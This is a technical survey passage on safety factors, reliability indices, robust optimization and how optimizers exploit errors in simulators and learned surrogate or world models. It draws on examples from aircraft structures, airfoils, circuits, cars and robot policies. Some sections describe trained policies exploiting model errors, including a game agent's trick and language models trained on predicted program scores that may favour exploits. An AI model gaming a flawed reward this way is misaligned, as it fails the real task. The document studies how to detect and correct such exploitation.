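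Changing the engine can expose some of these shared errors. In *AGILE*, researchers do this by running the trained policies in MuJoCo and measuring how well they follow commands. This test serves the same purpose as the second solver in optical design. It can reveal a policy that depends on one engine's shortcuts, but not one that depends on an assumption both engines share, such as perfectly rigid ground.

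## Safety factors, robust optimization and reliability targets in design practice

Researchers who train robots in simulation can watch a policy fail, adjust the simulator and try again, but engineers can't develop airliners or bridges that way. They have to act on predictions they know are imperfect, so they add margins. Most of these margins come from experience with conventional designs and may not suit a design found by an optimizer.

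### The factor of 1.5 in aircraft design

The limit load is the largest load that designers expect an aircraft to meet in service. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires them to multiply it by a safety factor of 1.5 unless another rule applies. If the limit load on a wing is 100 tonnes, the wing must carry 100 tonnes without harmful permanent deformation and 150 tonnes without breaking.

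The safety factor of 1.5 came from experience rather than theory. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, trace it to the US Air Corps, which adopted it for tail loads in 1930 and made it a formal design requirement in 1934. Designers had nominally used 2.0 before, but aircraft with an implied factor of 1.5 were flying safely.

According to Zipay and colleagues, the safety factor covers loads above the limit, the extra bending that such loads cause, and parts that are within tolerance but thinner than the analysis assumed. They insist that it does not cover errors in the structural analysis. In practice, the margin protects against any cause of overload, but a designer who relies on it to absorb solver error is counting it twice. If the analysis underestimates a stress by a third, the part will still survive the limit load but have no margin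 left for a severe gust.

A larger safety factor makes the aircraft heavier. Zipay and colleagues cite a study of aluminium aircraft in which structural weight grew as the factor to the power 0.604, so reducing the factor from 1.5 to 1.4, a common value for spacecraft, saves about 4% of the weight. They also describe a simple model where loads follow a normal distribution and every aircraft is exactly as strong as the rules require. If the limit load is three standard deviations, a factor of 1.5 puts failure at 4.5 standard deviations, with a probability of 3.4 in a million. A factor of 1.4 puts it at 4.2, with a probability of 13 in a million, about four times as high.

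The safety factor of 1.5 explains only part of the safety of airliners. In *Effects of Error, Variability, Testing and Safety Factors on Aircraft Safety*, Acar, Kale and Haftka modelled a typical structure with errors in the analysis and variation in loads, materials and dimensions. With the factor alone, the probability of failure was between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Adding conservative material strengths and certification tests reduced it to about 1 in 10 million. *Structural Safety Measures for Airplanes* (Acar, Kale and colleagues, 2006) puts the actual rate at about 1 in 100 million per flight segment. Conservative load estimates and redundant parts may account for the difference.

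### The reliability index

A safety factor does not take into account how much loads and strengths vary. Reliability-based design does, and it starts from a limit state, which Köhler (2025), in *Structural Safety Criteria*, defines as

G = strength − load.

The structure fails when G is negative. The reliability index is

β = −Φ⁻¹(failure probability),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. If strength and load are independent and normal, β is the average of G divided by its standard deviation.

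Suppose the average strength is 150 with a standard deviation of 15, and the average load is 100 with a standard deviation of 10. Then

β = (150 − 100) / √(15² + 10²) = 2.77,

and the failure probability is about 0.3%. The average strength is 1.5 times the average load in every row of this table, but the risk differs enormously:

| Standard deviation of strength | Standard deviation of load | Reliability index | Failure probability |
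|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 5 | 5.55 | 1 in 70 million |
| 15 | 10 | 2.77 | 0.3% |
| 30 | 20 | 1.39 | 8% |

Most real limit states involve many uncertain quantities, and each evaluation of G may require a simulation. The first-order reliability method replaces the full probability calculation with a search for one point. It transforms each uncertain quantity into a standard normal variable, so the most likely state is at the origin and states become less likely with distance from it. It then finds the point on the failure boundary, G = 0, closest to the origin, and treats the boundary as flat. The distance from the origin to that point is the reliability index.

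In the example, write the strength as 150 + 15a and the load as 100 + 10b, where a and b are standard normal. The failure boundary is the line

50 + 15a − 10b = 0.

The boundary's closest point to the origin is a = −2.31, b = 1.54, at a distance of 2.77. Strength and load are both 115.4 there, so the most likely failure combines a somewhat weak structure with a somewhat heavy load. The method is exact here because the boundary is straight.

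If the boundary curves around the origin, the method can badly underestimate the risk. Suppose a structure fails when a² + b² exceeds 9. The closest boundary point is at distance 3, so the method estimates a failure probability of 0.13%, but the true probability is e^(−4.5), or 1.1%. An optimizer that minimizes weight while keeping the computed index above a target could exploit this error, because it gets no penalty for the additional risk.

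### Where the targets come from

The Eurocodes, Europe's standards for buildings and other structures, set a target index of 3.8 over 50 years for ordinary buildings, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000. Most engineers never calculate the index. They multiply a high estimate of the load by one partial safety factor, divide a low estimate of the strength by another, and check that the strength still exceeds the load. The committees that write the codes choose these factors so that typical structures come close to the target.

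Such small probabilities depend on the tails of the distributions, which are very hard to measure. Suppose the average strength in the example rises to 200, with a standard deviation of 20. With normal distributions, the failure probability is 3.9 in a million. With lognormal distributions that have the same averages and standard deviations, it is 0.45 in a million, almost nine times lower. We could hardly tell from a few dozen strength tests which distribution is right. The index is therefore more useful for comparing designs under the same assumptions than for predicting how many buildings will fail.

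*Hidden safety in structural design codes* (Teichgräber, Köhler and Straub, 2022) explains that committees typically set reliability targets at the average reliability of structures built under the existing rules, assuming that society accepts this level, rather than deriving them from first principles.

### Worst-case and mean-variance optimization

Robust optimization includes uncertainty in the search itself. Let f(p, z) be the cost of design p under conditions z, such as a load or a flight speed. The worst-case formulation looks for the design that minimizes

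the largest value of f(p, z) over all z in a chosen set.

The mean-variance formulation minimizes

mean of f + k × standard deviation of f,

or uses the variance in place of the standard deviation. The designer chooses the weight k. Beyer and Sendhoff's 2007 survey of robust optimization covers both approaches.

In 1997 Ben-Tal and Nemirovski applied the worst-case approach to trusses. A truss optimized for one load may have almost no stiffness against others, so they optimized for small occasional forces as well as the main loads. As a simplified example, suppose a designer can divide one unit of stiffness between the vertical and horizontal directions, and the main load is one unit downward. Minimizing compliance for that load puts all the stiffness in the vertical direction, so the slightest sideways push causes collapse.

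Now let the load be anywhere in an ellipse that extends 1 unit vertically and 0.1 units horizontally. If v and h are the two stiffnesses, the worst compliance is the larger of

1/v and 0.01/h.

The best division is about 0.99 vertical and 0.01 horizontal, with a worst compliance of 1.01. Protecting against sideways forces reduces performance under the main load by only 1%. But the result depends on the set of loads. A force the designer left out may still cause collapse, and a set that is far too large makes the structure unnecessarily heavy.

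The mean-variance formulation can reject a design for performing better than expected. Suppose design A always costs 100, while design B costs 80 half the time and 100 the other half. B is never worse than A. Its mean cost is 90 and its standard deviation is 10, so with k = 2 it scores 90 + 2 × 10 = 110. A scores 100, so the optimizer chooses A. Jofre and Doostan's penalty on variation in drag can have the same drawback.

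### Steady drag reduction at NASA Langley

In *Robust Airfoil Optimization to Achieve Consistent Drag Reduction Over a Mach Range*, Li, Huyse and Padula (2001) wanted to reduce an airfoil's drag at every speed in a range, without the bumps that Drela's optimizer had produced. They began by proving a version of Drela's estimate that more shape parameters require more flight conditions.

Suppose a designer minimizes a weighted sum of the drag at r Mach numbers by adjusting m shape parameters. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the drag at Mach number i. At the optimum,

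w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wᵣgᵣ = 0,

so each gradient is a combination of the others, and together they span at most r − 1 directions. If r is no larger than m, there is a change of shape at right angles to all of them. A small step of size t in that direction changes the drag at the sampled speeds only in proportion to t². At an unsampled speed, it can reduce the drag in proportion to t. The design is therefore tuned to the sampled speeds and stops being optimal as soon as the designer adds such a speed, whatever its weight. Avoiding this with fixed weights takes at least m + 1 Mach numbers, or 21 for an airfoil with 20 parameters.

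The Langley scheme instead adjusts the weights at every step. It looks for the smallest shape change that should reduce drag by the same percentage at all the sampled speeds. Li and colleagues recommend choosing a percentage larger than the solver's numerical error, because a smaller predicted gain might not be real. If the error is 0.5%, for example, each step might aim for 1%.

They tested the scheme on the NACA 0012 airfoil with 20 parameters and four Mach numbers between 0.7 and 0.8. They compared it with a fixed-weight search and with an earlier method by Huyse and Lewis that randomly shifts the sampled speeds at each step. The table shows how much each method reduced drag at 24 speeds across the range.

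| Method | Reduction in average drag | Smallest reduction at any speed |
|---|---|---|
| Langley scheme | 70% | 1% |
| Fixed weights | 81% | 46% |
| Randomly shifted speeds | 83% | 50% |

The Langley scheme produced a smooth airfoil, and using three or eight speeds instead of four made little difference. But the fixed-weight airfoil had lower drag over the whole range, even though its drag dipped at the four sampled speeds, as the proof suggests. Li and colleagues explain that their scheme uses only local gradients and could not find a path to the better shapes that reduced drag at every speed along the way. Random shifting gave the best average, probably because the optimizer has no fixed set of conditions to exploit, which is also why domain randomization helps robots.

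All three searches used the Euler equations, which leave out the boundary layer. Making a design robust to changes in speed does not protect it from the errors this omission causes, and Li and colleagues warn that their airfoils may be unrealistic.

### How optimization uses up a margin

A uniform margin excludes designs only if it applies to a constraint, such as a maximum stress. *Reliability-based design optimization using optimum safety factors for large-scale problems* (Kharmanda and Antypas, 2018) notes that ordinary optimization usually pushes a design up to its constraints, leaving little or no room for uncertainty.

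Conventional designs are often stronger than the rules require. Engineers round thicknesses up to standard sizes and may use the same beam throughout a floor, although only one position needs one that strong. An optimizer that minimizes weight removes this incidental strength.

Suppose a structure has ten members that all carry the same uncertain load, and it collapses if any member fails. One member has an average strength of 150, as in the earlier example, and the other nine are 20% stronger. The structure's failure probability is about 0.3%, and almost all of that risk comes from the weakest member. If an optimizer trims the other nine to an average strength of 150, the probability rises to about 2.5%. Every member still has a factor of 1.5 between average strength and average load, so checking them one at a time would not detect the added risk.

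This calculation assumes that the members' strengths vary independently. If a solver error affected all members equally, they would tend to fail together, and trimming would add less risk. A structure that can redistribute load after one member fails would also be safer than the example. But optimization tends to remove that redundancy too, since a spare member adds weight and contributes nothing under the design loads.

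A factor of 1.5 also cannot cover every error an optimizer might find. It would not make up for the fourfold loss of buckling strength in the thin struts described earlier.

### Margins on fitted models

When simulations are slow, designers often fit a fast approximation, called a surrogate, to a limited number of results. An unbiased surrogate underestimates the stress about half the time, so a designer may add a margin. Picheny, Kim and colleagues compared several ways to add this margin in *Conservative Predictions Using Surrogate Modeling*.

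One of their tests concerned the maximum stress in a torque arm, a car part with seven adjustable dimensions. They fitted surrogates to 300 finite element results and checked them on 1,000 others. Making 95% of the predictions safe increased the typical error by about 80%, and some predictions were still far too low. In another test, on a standard mathematical function, a surrogate with a target of 97% safe predictions sometimes achieved only about 70%, depending on which points they had sampled.

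On that function, adding a constant was much better than multiplying by a safety factor. A factor adds a margin proportional to the predicted value, but the surrogate's error did not depend on that value. A margin based on the surrogate's estimate of its local error was often better at preventing the largest unsafe errors. This margin is larger where the surrogate has little data, as in the pessimistic methods used with learned models.

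*Using cross-validation for reducing risk of non-conservative surrogates in design optimization* (Viana, 2009) proposes leaving out some of the data, predicting the omitted results from the rest, and using the prediction errors to set the safety margin. This avoids extra simulations, but it measures errors only at designs the researchers sampled.

Picheny and colleagues did not optimize the part, and a surrogate that errs on the safe side 95% of the time can give almost no assurance that an optimized design is safe. Suppose 1,000 designs are lighter than any safe design, and the true stress in each is slightly above the limit. The surrogate will reject about 950 of them and accept about 50. A search for the lightest design the surrogate accepts will choose one of those 50, all of which are unsafe. The designer can correct this by running the full simulation on the chosen design, adding the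 result to the surrogate's data and searching again.

### More accurate models with old factors

A better simulator can also make structures less safe if the safety factors stay the same. Teichgräber and colleagues studied this with the wind loads in the Eurocode, whose simple formulas tend to overestimate the load. They call the resulting protection, which comes on top of the safety factors, hidden safety. Local wind measurements and wind-tunnel tests of the planned building remove this protection because they give more accurate loads.

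In calculations for a range of typical structures, using the more accurate loads with the old factors reduced the required strength to 62% of its previous average and made the average failure probability 4.2 times as high. An additional safety factor of 1.2 on the wind load restored the original reliability. The required strength was then 70% of its previous average, so the better model still saved material at the same level of safety.

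The effect varied between parts of the wind model. The standard formula for terrain and height was strongly biased toward safety, and replacing it tripled the failure probability. For the structure's response to gusts, the researchers assumed no bias, and a more accurate model reduced the failure probability by 20%. These results depend on assumptions about the errors in the old and new models, and those errors are hard to measure.

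The study shows that a factor calibrated with one method of analysis may be wrong for another. It did not involve an optimizer, but an optimizer could remove hidden safety in a similar way, by choosing designs for which the formulas underestimate the load.

### Tests before certification

Aircraft makers can point out that they test structures as well as calculate their strength. FAA's *Proof of Structure* (2014), guidance from the US aviation regulator, says that manufacturers must demonstrate strength by testing unless experience has shown the analysis to be reliable. For complex modern structures, it accepts finite element models as reliable only when full-scale tests have validated them.

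The amount of testing a structure needs depends on how similar it is to structures already tested. If it is nearly identical, it may need no new tests. A structure with a significantly different shape, material or load path counts as new and normally needs tests up to and beyond the limit load. An optimized part with an unusual layout would probably count as new.

Testing is well suited to catching designs that exploit solver errors, because such an error weakens every copy of the design, including the one tested. Acar and colleagues found that certification tests improve safety most when safety factors are low and the uncertainty comes mainly from such systematic errors.

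Tests are less effective at catching differences between copies. If one copy in ten is dangerously weak, a test of a single copy will miss the problem 90% of the time. Tests could miss the same kind of problem in the truss columns that optimization made sensitive to small bends, since the tested column might be unusually straight. The FAA guidance makes some allowance for variation in materials. A manufacturer that relies on tests alone for a metal part with no backup may have to raise the test loads by 15%.

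Manufacturers also can't test every load case, because loading a structure to 1.5 times the limit load often deforms it permanently. They usually choose which cases to test based partly on the computed margins. If the solver underestimates the stress in one case, engineers may leave that case out.

A test can even overstate how long a structure will last in service. TU Delft's *Safety Philosophies* (2018) describes the fatigue test of the Comet, an early jet airliner. The test structure lasted about 16,000 flights, but two aircraft in service broke up after about 1,000. Engineers had previously overloaded the test structure to check its strength, which redistributed the stresses and relieved the places where cracks would start. An aircraft taken from service lasted only 3,000 flights in a repeat of the test.

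For most buildings and bridges, a full-scale test to failure isn't practical. Their designers depend much more on the margins in the codes.

### What a safe record is evidence of

The safety of existing structures is good evidence that the codes as a whole, including their loads, formulas, factors and inspections, work for familiar kinds of design. It is much weaker evidence for any one of these parts. The Air Corps adopted a safety factor of 1.5 based on aircraft that were designed without computer optimization, as were most of the buildings used to set today's reliability targets.

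The record is also weaker evidence for the accuracy of elasticity solvers than it appears. If a solver underestimated every stress by 10%, a structure with a safety factor of 1.5 would still fail only under extreme loads, so decades of safe operation might not reveal the error. Optical chips have no comparable margin. An error that causes one decibel of loss appears in the first measurement, so measurements of the published chips are a more direct test of their solvers than the safety of most buildings is.

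## Tests of designs and policies optimized against learned models

Many surrogates are neural networks trained on a few thousand results from a slow simulator. Such a network does not solve the physical equations, so theorems about solvers, such as Céa's lemma, do not apply to it.

Training reduces the network's average error on past examples, but that average can become irrelevant when a strong search concentrates on unusual designs. The network also returns a score for every input, even a shape unlike anything in its training data, and the score usually changes smoothly with the input. A gradient search can therefore follow rising scores into regions where no training example has corrected the network's predictions. The checkerboard error was also dangerous because it was large on some designs and the gradient led the search to them.

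### Designs rescored by the original simulator

Researchers can find out how much a network overestimates an optimized design's performance by running the original simulator on the design. This measures only the network's error relative to that simulator, which may have errors of its own.

Yang, Azizzadenesheli and Ren (2025), in *Deep Physics Prior for First Order Inverse Optimization*, trained a network on 6,000 examples of fluid flowing through a porous material. Given the permeability at each point, the network predicts the pressure. They then searched for a permeability pattern a that would produce a target pressure T. If P(a) is the true pressure and N(a) the network's prediction,

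P(a) − T = [N(a) − T] + [P(a) − N(a)].

The search can reduce the first bracket to zero, and any remaining mismatch is the network's error. The table shows the mismatch for three search methods.

| Search | Relative error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from a random pattern | 88% | 757 |
| Gradient descent from a generated first guess | 13% | 9.4 |
| Gradient descent among generated patterns only | 2.3% | 0.24 |

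The same equation describes this flow and steady heat conduction. Replacing a finite element solver with a network removed the solver's guarantees, although the physics stayed the same.

The random start did much better, with an error of 5%, when the material had only two possible permeabilities. One likely reason is that this version of the problem had no permeabilities near zero, which make the true pressure enormous.

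In *EngiBench*, Felten, Apaza and colleagues (2025) tested surrogates for a power converter, a circuit that changes one DC voltage into another. The design has ten parameters: six capacitances, three inductances and the fraction of time the switches are on. A good circuit delivers a quarter of the input voltage with little ripple. The researchers trained networks on about 9,700 simulated circuits and used an evolutionary search to find the best trade-offs between the two goals. They did this ten times, training new networks each time.

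Recomputing the chosen circuits with NgSpice, a standard circuit simulator, shifted the trade-off curve in all ten runs. A statistical test for a difference between the predicted and recomputed curves gave its lowest possible p-value, 0.001, each time. The test does not measure how much performance the circuits lost.

The search stayed within the parameter ranges covered by the training data. But 9,700 points in ten dimensions are equivalent to a grid with about 2.5 points per axis, so most of that space was far from any training example. Diodes and switches also make the ripple change abruptly, and the training data included few circuits with very large ripple for the networks to learn from.

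The results for cars are more encouraging. In *Flow-Corrected Shape Optimization*, Seiler, Talabot and colleagues (2026) described each car by 2,048 numbers, which one network turns into a three-dimensional shape. A second network, trained on 836 simulated cars, predicts the air pressure on the surface and uses it to predict the drag. They used several search methods to reduce the predicted drag by 30%, then simulated 20 cars from each method in the flow solver OpenFOAM. For four of the methods, the average drag reduction in OpenFOAM was between 17% and 21%.

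Part of this gap arises because the network predicts only pressure drag, while OpenFOAM also includes friction along the surface. If friction stayed constant, it would have to make up 30% to 42% of the total drag to explain the whole gap. Seiler and colleagues call friction drag negligible for cars, so most of the gap probably comes from errors in the network's predictions. More than half of the predicted improvement still appeared in the OpenFOAM results.

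The method with the smallest real reduction in drag produced the most realistic cars. Other methods smoothed the body into a blob or merged the wheels into it. These shapes do have less drag, so the fault lies in the score, which did not require the car to have wheels. Some shapes were so distorted that the flow simulation failed.

### Policies trained inside learned models

A world model predicts the results of an agent's actions, so the agent can train in it without using the real system. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned version of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs. The agent found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing, but it did not work in the real game. Making the model's predictions more random made the trick harder to use, much as varied noise did in Jakobi's simulations of wheeled robots.

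Policies can still transfer poorly from a model trained in the ordinary way. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) trained each model on a million steps of a control task in MuJoCo, which stood in for reality. They then trained a new policy entirely inside the learned model and tested it in MuJoCo. With ordinary model training, the policies failed on three of four tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with an arm. These failures are stronger evidence of poor transfer than of exploitation, because a policy can also fail when the model is too inaccurate to teach the task.

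Training against a learned model can succeed. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write programs for data-science competitions. Running each program is slow, so they had another copy of the language model predict its score from the code. The table gives their larger model's average percentiles on the competitions' leaderboards.

| Source of the training scores | Computing time (GPU-hours) | MLE-Dojo benchmark | DSBench benchmark |
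|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 9.6 | 23.9 |
| Running every program | 1,174 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| Predictions only | 330 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| Predictions corrected by some real runs | 349 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

Training on predictions alone achieved about 70% of the improvement from training on real scores on the first benchmark and 56% on the second. The researchers repeated the experiment with a simulated robot arm, using a model that rates progress from eight frames of video. Training on these ratings alone raised the success rate from 37.4% to 39.2%, while training on actual success or failure raised it to 38.3%. These differences are too small to show which signal is better, but the policy did not collapse.

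Both models score finished attempts and do not predict a sequence of future states. Their success is therefore weak evidence about world models that generate long imagined runs, where errors can build up from step to step.

### Short runs from real states

Keeping simulated runs short is one way to limit that build-up of error. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, start each run from a state that the real system has visited and use the model to predict only the next k steps. A policy can still learn a long task because real experience supplies starting points from every stage of it.

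Their analysis shows when this is worthwhile. Let r be the largest reward per step, and let γ be the discount factor, so a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its value. Let a measure how far the new policy's actions differ from those of the policy that gathered the data, and let m be the model's error on the states that the new policy visits. Their bound on how much the model can overrate the policy simplifies to

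2r [γᵏa/(1 − γ)² + km/(1 − γ)].

As the runs get longer, the first term shrinks because the training data reflect more of the new policy's behavior, and the second grows because the model makes more predictions. With γ = 0.99, the best length is about 11 steps if m is 90% of a, and about 70 steps if m is half of a. If m is larger than a, the best length under the bound is zero, which means not using the model.

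Janner and colleagues first assumed, as a worst case, that m equals the model's error on the old data plus 2a. That sum is always larger than a, so their first bound never favored using the model. They then measured how the model's error changed as the policy moved away from the data. The error rose more slowly for models trained on more data, which justified short runs.

Short runs cannot prevent an exploit that needs only one step. If a model adds energy whenever a foot hits the ground, a one-step run that starts just before the impact will include the false gain.

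### What an ensemble cannot detect

Janner and colleagues also train several networks from different starting points and pick one at random for each prediction. A policy then gains less from exploiting an error that only one network makes, for the same reason as in domain randomization. The spread between the networks' predictions can also be used to estimate their error.

But networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. Suppose each of seven networks has errors with standard deviation s, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.8. Averaging their predictions reduces the standard deviation of the error only to

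s√(0.8 + 0.2/7) = 0.91s.

The networks' predictions would typically differ from their average by only about 0.45s. A designer who used this spread to estimate the error would underestimate it by half.

Felten and colleagues averaged seven networks for each goal in their power converter, and the trade-off curves still moved. They conclude that averaging reduced the variation between networks but did not correct the bias in regions with little data.

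### Pessimism

A pessimistic search lowers each predicted score by an estimate of its possible error. Let u(p) be that estimate for design p, and suppose it is never too small, so that the difference between S(p) and R(p) is at most u(p). The search chooses the design C with the highest value of S(p) − u(p). If B is again the best real design,

R(C) ≥ S(C) − u(C) ≥ S(B) − u(B) ≥ R(B) − 2u(B).

The loss is therefore at most twice the uncertainty about the best design. Unlike the 2e bound, this result holds even if the model is very wrong about other designs, as long as u is large for them. In the earlier example of one bad design in a million, setting u = 100 for that design would lower its score from 100 to zero, and the search would not choose it.

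Two methods from 2020 apply this idea to policies learned from a fixed set of past data. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward at every simulated step, and the penalty is based on the uncertainty of an ensemble of learned models. MOReL uses disagreement between the models in an ensemble to classify situations as known or unknown. If a simulated run enters an unknown situation, the run ends with a large negative reward.

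A pessimistic search, which subtracts uncertainty from each predicted score, can reject a good design simply because it is unfamiliar. Suppose the best design has a predicted and real score of 50, and a more conventional one scores 35 with an uncertainty of 1. If the uncertainty about the best design is 10, the search compares 40 with 34 and chooses correctly. If it is 20, the search compares 30 with 34 and chooses the conventional design, whose real score is 15 points lower.

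The guarantee also fails for designs where u is too small, and an optimizer will favor those designs. The penalty on estimated error for heated plates had a firmer basis because the program computed the estimate from the heat equation. Agreement between networks is a weaker check on whether their predictions satisfy the physics.

### Staying near the data

Another approach restricts the search to designs that resemble the training examples. Yang, Azizzadenesheli and Ren trained a generator to produce realistic permeability patterns from random inputs. They then searched over the generator's inputs instead of the patterns themselves, which gave the 2.3% error in the table above.

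They prove a version of the 2e bound for this method. The final mismatch is at most

best possible mismatch + Lg + 2e.

Here g measures how closely the generator can reproduce the best pattern, L limits how fast the network's prediction can change as the pattern changes, and e is the network's largest error on patterns the generator can produce. The bound no longer depends on errors for other patterns, but it still requires a limit on the error that holds for every pattern the generator can produce.

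Seiler and colleagues use a correction step instead of a strict limit. After every 20 gradient steps, they mix the numbers that describe the car with 20% random noise. A generative model trained on real cars then removes the noise and pulls the shape back toward a plausible car. Unguided, this correction could also undo the improvement, so they steer it toward the score that the gradient steps had reached. In a simpler test, where the task was to reduce a chair's volume by 70%, the guided version succeeded on every chair within the allotted time, and the unguided version succeeded on 70% of the chairs.

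The corrected cars had the smallest average error in predicted drag coefficient, 0.041, compared with 0.045 to 0.061 for the other methods. But their drag fell by 17% in the flow simulation instead of the predicted 30%. Keeping designs close to the training shapes does not remove the network's errors on those designs. It can also exclude good but unusual designs. For example, a generator trained only on conventional optical components would probably never produce the irregular layouts that worked in Piggott and colleagues' splitter.

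### Abstention

A model can also return no design when its prediction seems unreliable. In *Generative Inverse Design with Abstention via Diagonal Flow Matching*, de Campos, Krebs and Gottschalk (2026) built this option into a network that turns a requested performance into a design. The network starts with random numbers and the requested performance values, then gradually transforms the random numbers into a design and the performance values into zeros.

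If the last values are not close to zero, the network has handled the request poorly. The size of the deviation is therefore a warning that takes no extra work to compute. A second check replaces these values with exact zeros and runs the transformation backward. If the recovered performance differs from the request, the design is doubtful.

The researchers generated designs for 1,000 requests and discarded the 20% with the largest deviations from zero. This reduced the average error of the remaining designs by 8% to 27%, depending on the dataset. For comparison, if errors followed an exponential distribution, a perfect ranking would reduce the average by 40%. Ensemble spread was a much worse guide to error. On problems with many design parameters, discarding the designs with the largest spread increased the average error. Using ensemble spread to pick the best of ten designs for the same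 request often did worse than picking at random.

For two of the five datasets, a gas turbine combustor and an airfoil, the "true" performance came from another learned surrogate, so an error common to both networks would not have appeared in those results.

Abstention misses confident mistakes, and a strong search makes them more likely. Discarding a fifth of the designs helps when each request produces one design, but an optimizer that tries millions can find one with both a false high score and a small deviation from zero.

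### Retraining where the optimizer goes

The most direct remedy is to run the original simulator on the winning design, add the result to the training data, retrain the network and search again. In the example of one bad design in a million, a single round would expose the error, and the next search would find the best real design. A network usually has many errors, so the process takes more rounds. Each new result may also correct the predictions for similar designs, but retraining can create new errors elsewhere.

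Janner and colleagues follow this procedure for policies. They collect new data by running the current policy on the real system, retrain the networks on all the data, and then improve the policy inside the new model. If the policy exploits an error in the model, it soon reaches the real situation where the prediction is wrong.

Designers can stop when the network's score for the chosen design matches the simulator's. The shortfall, S(C) − R(C), is then zero, but the network may still score a better design too low, so that the search never proposes it. Researchers can reduce this risk by testing designs that the search did not choose, especially where the network is uncertain.

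### Searching for the policy that a model misleads most

Instead of waiting for an optimizer to stumble on a model's errors, researchers can train a policy to look for them. Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, gave a theoretical reason for doing so. They consider a model that must serve for tasks chosen later, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step. For any such task, the loss from using the policy that looks best in the model is at most

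2γ/(1 − γ)² × (error along B + error along C),

where B is the best real policy and C is the one that looks best in the model. Each error is the average fraction of probability that the model misplaces when that policy runs inside it. Nobody knows B or C before choosing the task, so Rigter and colleagues replace both errors with the largest error that any policy could encounter.

The resulting bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 it is 39,600 times the worst error, while the highest possible total score is 100, so it is informative only if that error is below about 0.25%. In practice, the bound is useful as a guide to collecting data. The method estimates the model's error in each of many environments and gathers more data where the estimate is high. It can still neglect an environment where the error is large but the estimate is small.

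Dann and colleagues relate the worst policy directly to reinforcement learning. At each step of a real run, let w be the distance between the real and predicted distributions of the next state. This is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose that moving the state by a distance w changes the expected future score by at most Lw. The model's error at that step can then change the total by at most γLw. Adding up the steps gives, for every policy,

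|real score − score in the model| ≤ γL × (total discounted error along the real run).

The last factor is the score the policy would earn if the reward at each step were the model's error. Finding the policy that maximizes this score is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Suppose the model misplaces an object by at most 1 millimetre per step, γ is 0.99, and moving the object by a metre changes the future score by at most 2 points. The total discounted error is then at most 0.1 metres, so no policy's score can be wrong by more than about 0.2 points.

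Another network, the critic, learns to tell real next states from predicted ones, which gives an estimate of the model's error. One policy seeks out situations where this estimate is high, the model trains on the data collected there, and the process repeats. In a small test, an agent had to pass through a gap in a wall with a strong wind around it. After training on randomly collected data, the model predicted the wind's effect incorrectly. The critic identified the windy region, and the next rounds of data collection concentrated there.

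Policies trained inside the new models came close to the best possible score on all four control tasks where policies trained inside ordinary models had mostly failed. The new models differed from the ordinary ones in both training method and data, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

In separate tests, the method reduced prediction errors in the hardest regions of five simulated systems by factors of 1.6 to 2.2. For the pendulum, the error in these regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081, but the average error over all states, the usual measure of accuracy, rose from 0.055 to 0.076.

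Unlike retraining only on winners, searching for errors of either sign can also reveal situations that the model underrates. But the theorem gives only an upper limit. A policy may accumulate large prediction errors that cancel or do not affect its score, so the policy that finds the most error need not be the one whose score is most wrong. The critic may also miss a subtle difference between real and predicted states. And the search has to run on the real system, which is easy when that system is a MuJoCo simulation but could damage an actual robot.

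### Bias and noise in predicted rewards

Some errors in a predicted score average out over repeated predictions, and others don't. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues write the predicted score of an attempt as

predicted score = true score + bias + noise.

The noise changes from one prediction to the next and averages zero, while the bias for a given attempt stays the same. A network that always returns the same score for the same input has no noise in this sense, so all its error is bias.

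Yang, Sarwar and colleagues prove that when a policy is trained on predictions alone, its true score falls short of the best possible score by at most the sum of three terms. The first shrinks as training continues. The second comes from noise and shrinks if each update changes the policy less. The third is proportional to the square of the largest bias, and neither longer training nor smaller updates reduce it.

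Only differences in bias between attempts do harm, because their training method compares each attempt with the average of its group.

To correct the predictions, they run the actual programs for about 10% of the groups and use the results to fit a curve that converts predicted scores into estimates of the true scores. The curve can never fall as the predicted score rises, and they refit it as new results arrive. They also give the real scores more weight in each update. For example, if noise makes the updates from predictions three times as variable as those from real runs, each group with real scores counts three times as much.

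Under certain conditions, the loss due to bias provably shrinks toward zero. For the larger language model, adding real runs without correcting the bias or reweighting gave an average percentile of 16.8 on the first benchmark. Correcting the bias alone raised it to 19.4, reweighting alone to 18.0, and both together to 21.6. Combining predicted progress with actual outcomes raised the robot arm's success rate to 41.2%, higher than with either signal alone.

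The correction curve gives the same corrected score to all programs with the same predicted score, whether they work or exploit the model's errors. Suppose the model predicts 0.9 for two equally common kinds of program whose true scores are 0.9 and 0.1. The curve converts both predictions to 0.5, which removes the average bias but does not train the policy to favor the program that works. Only the real runs can do that, and few of them will include an exploit that is new or rare.
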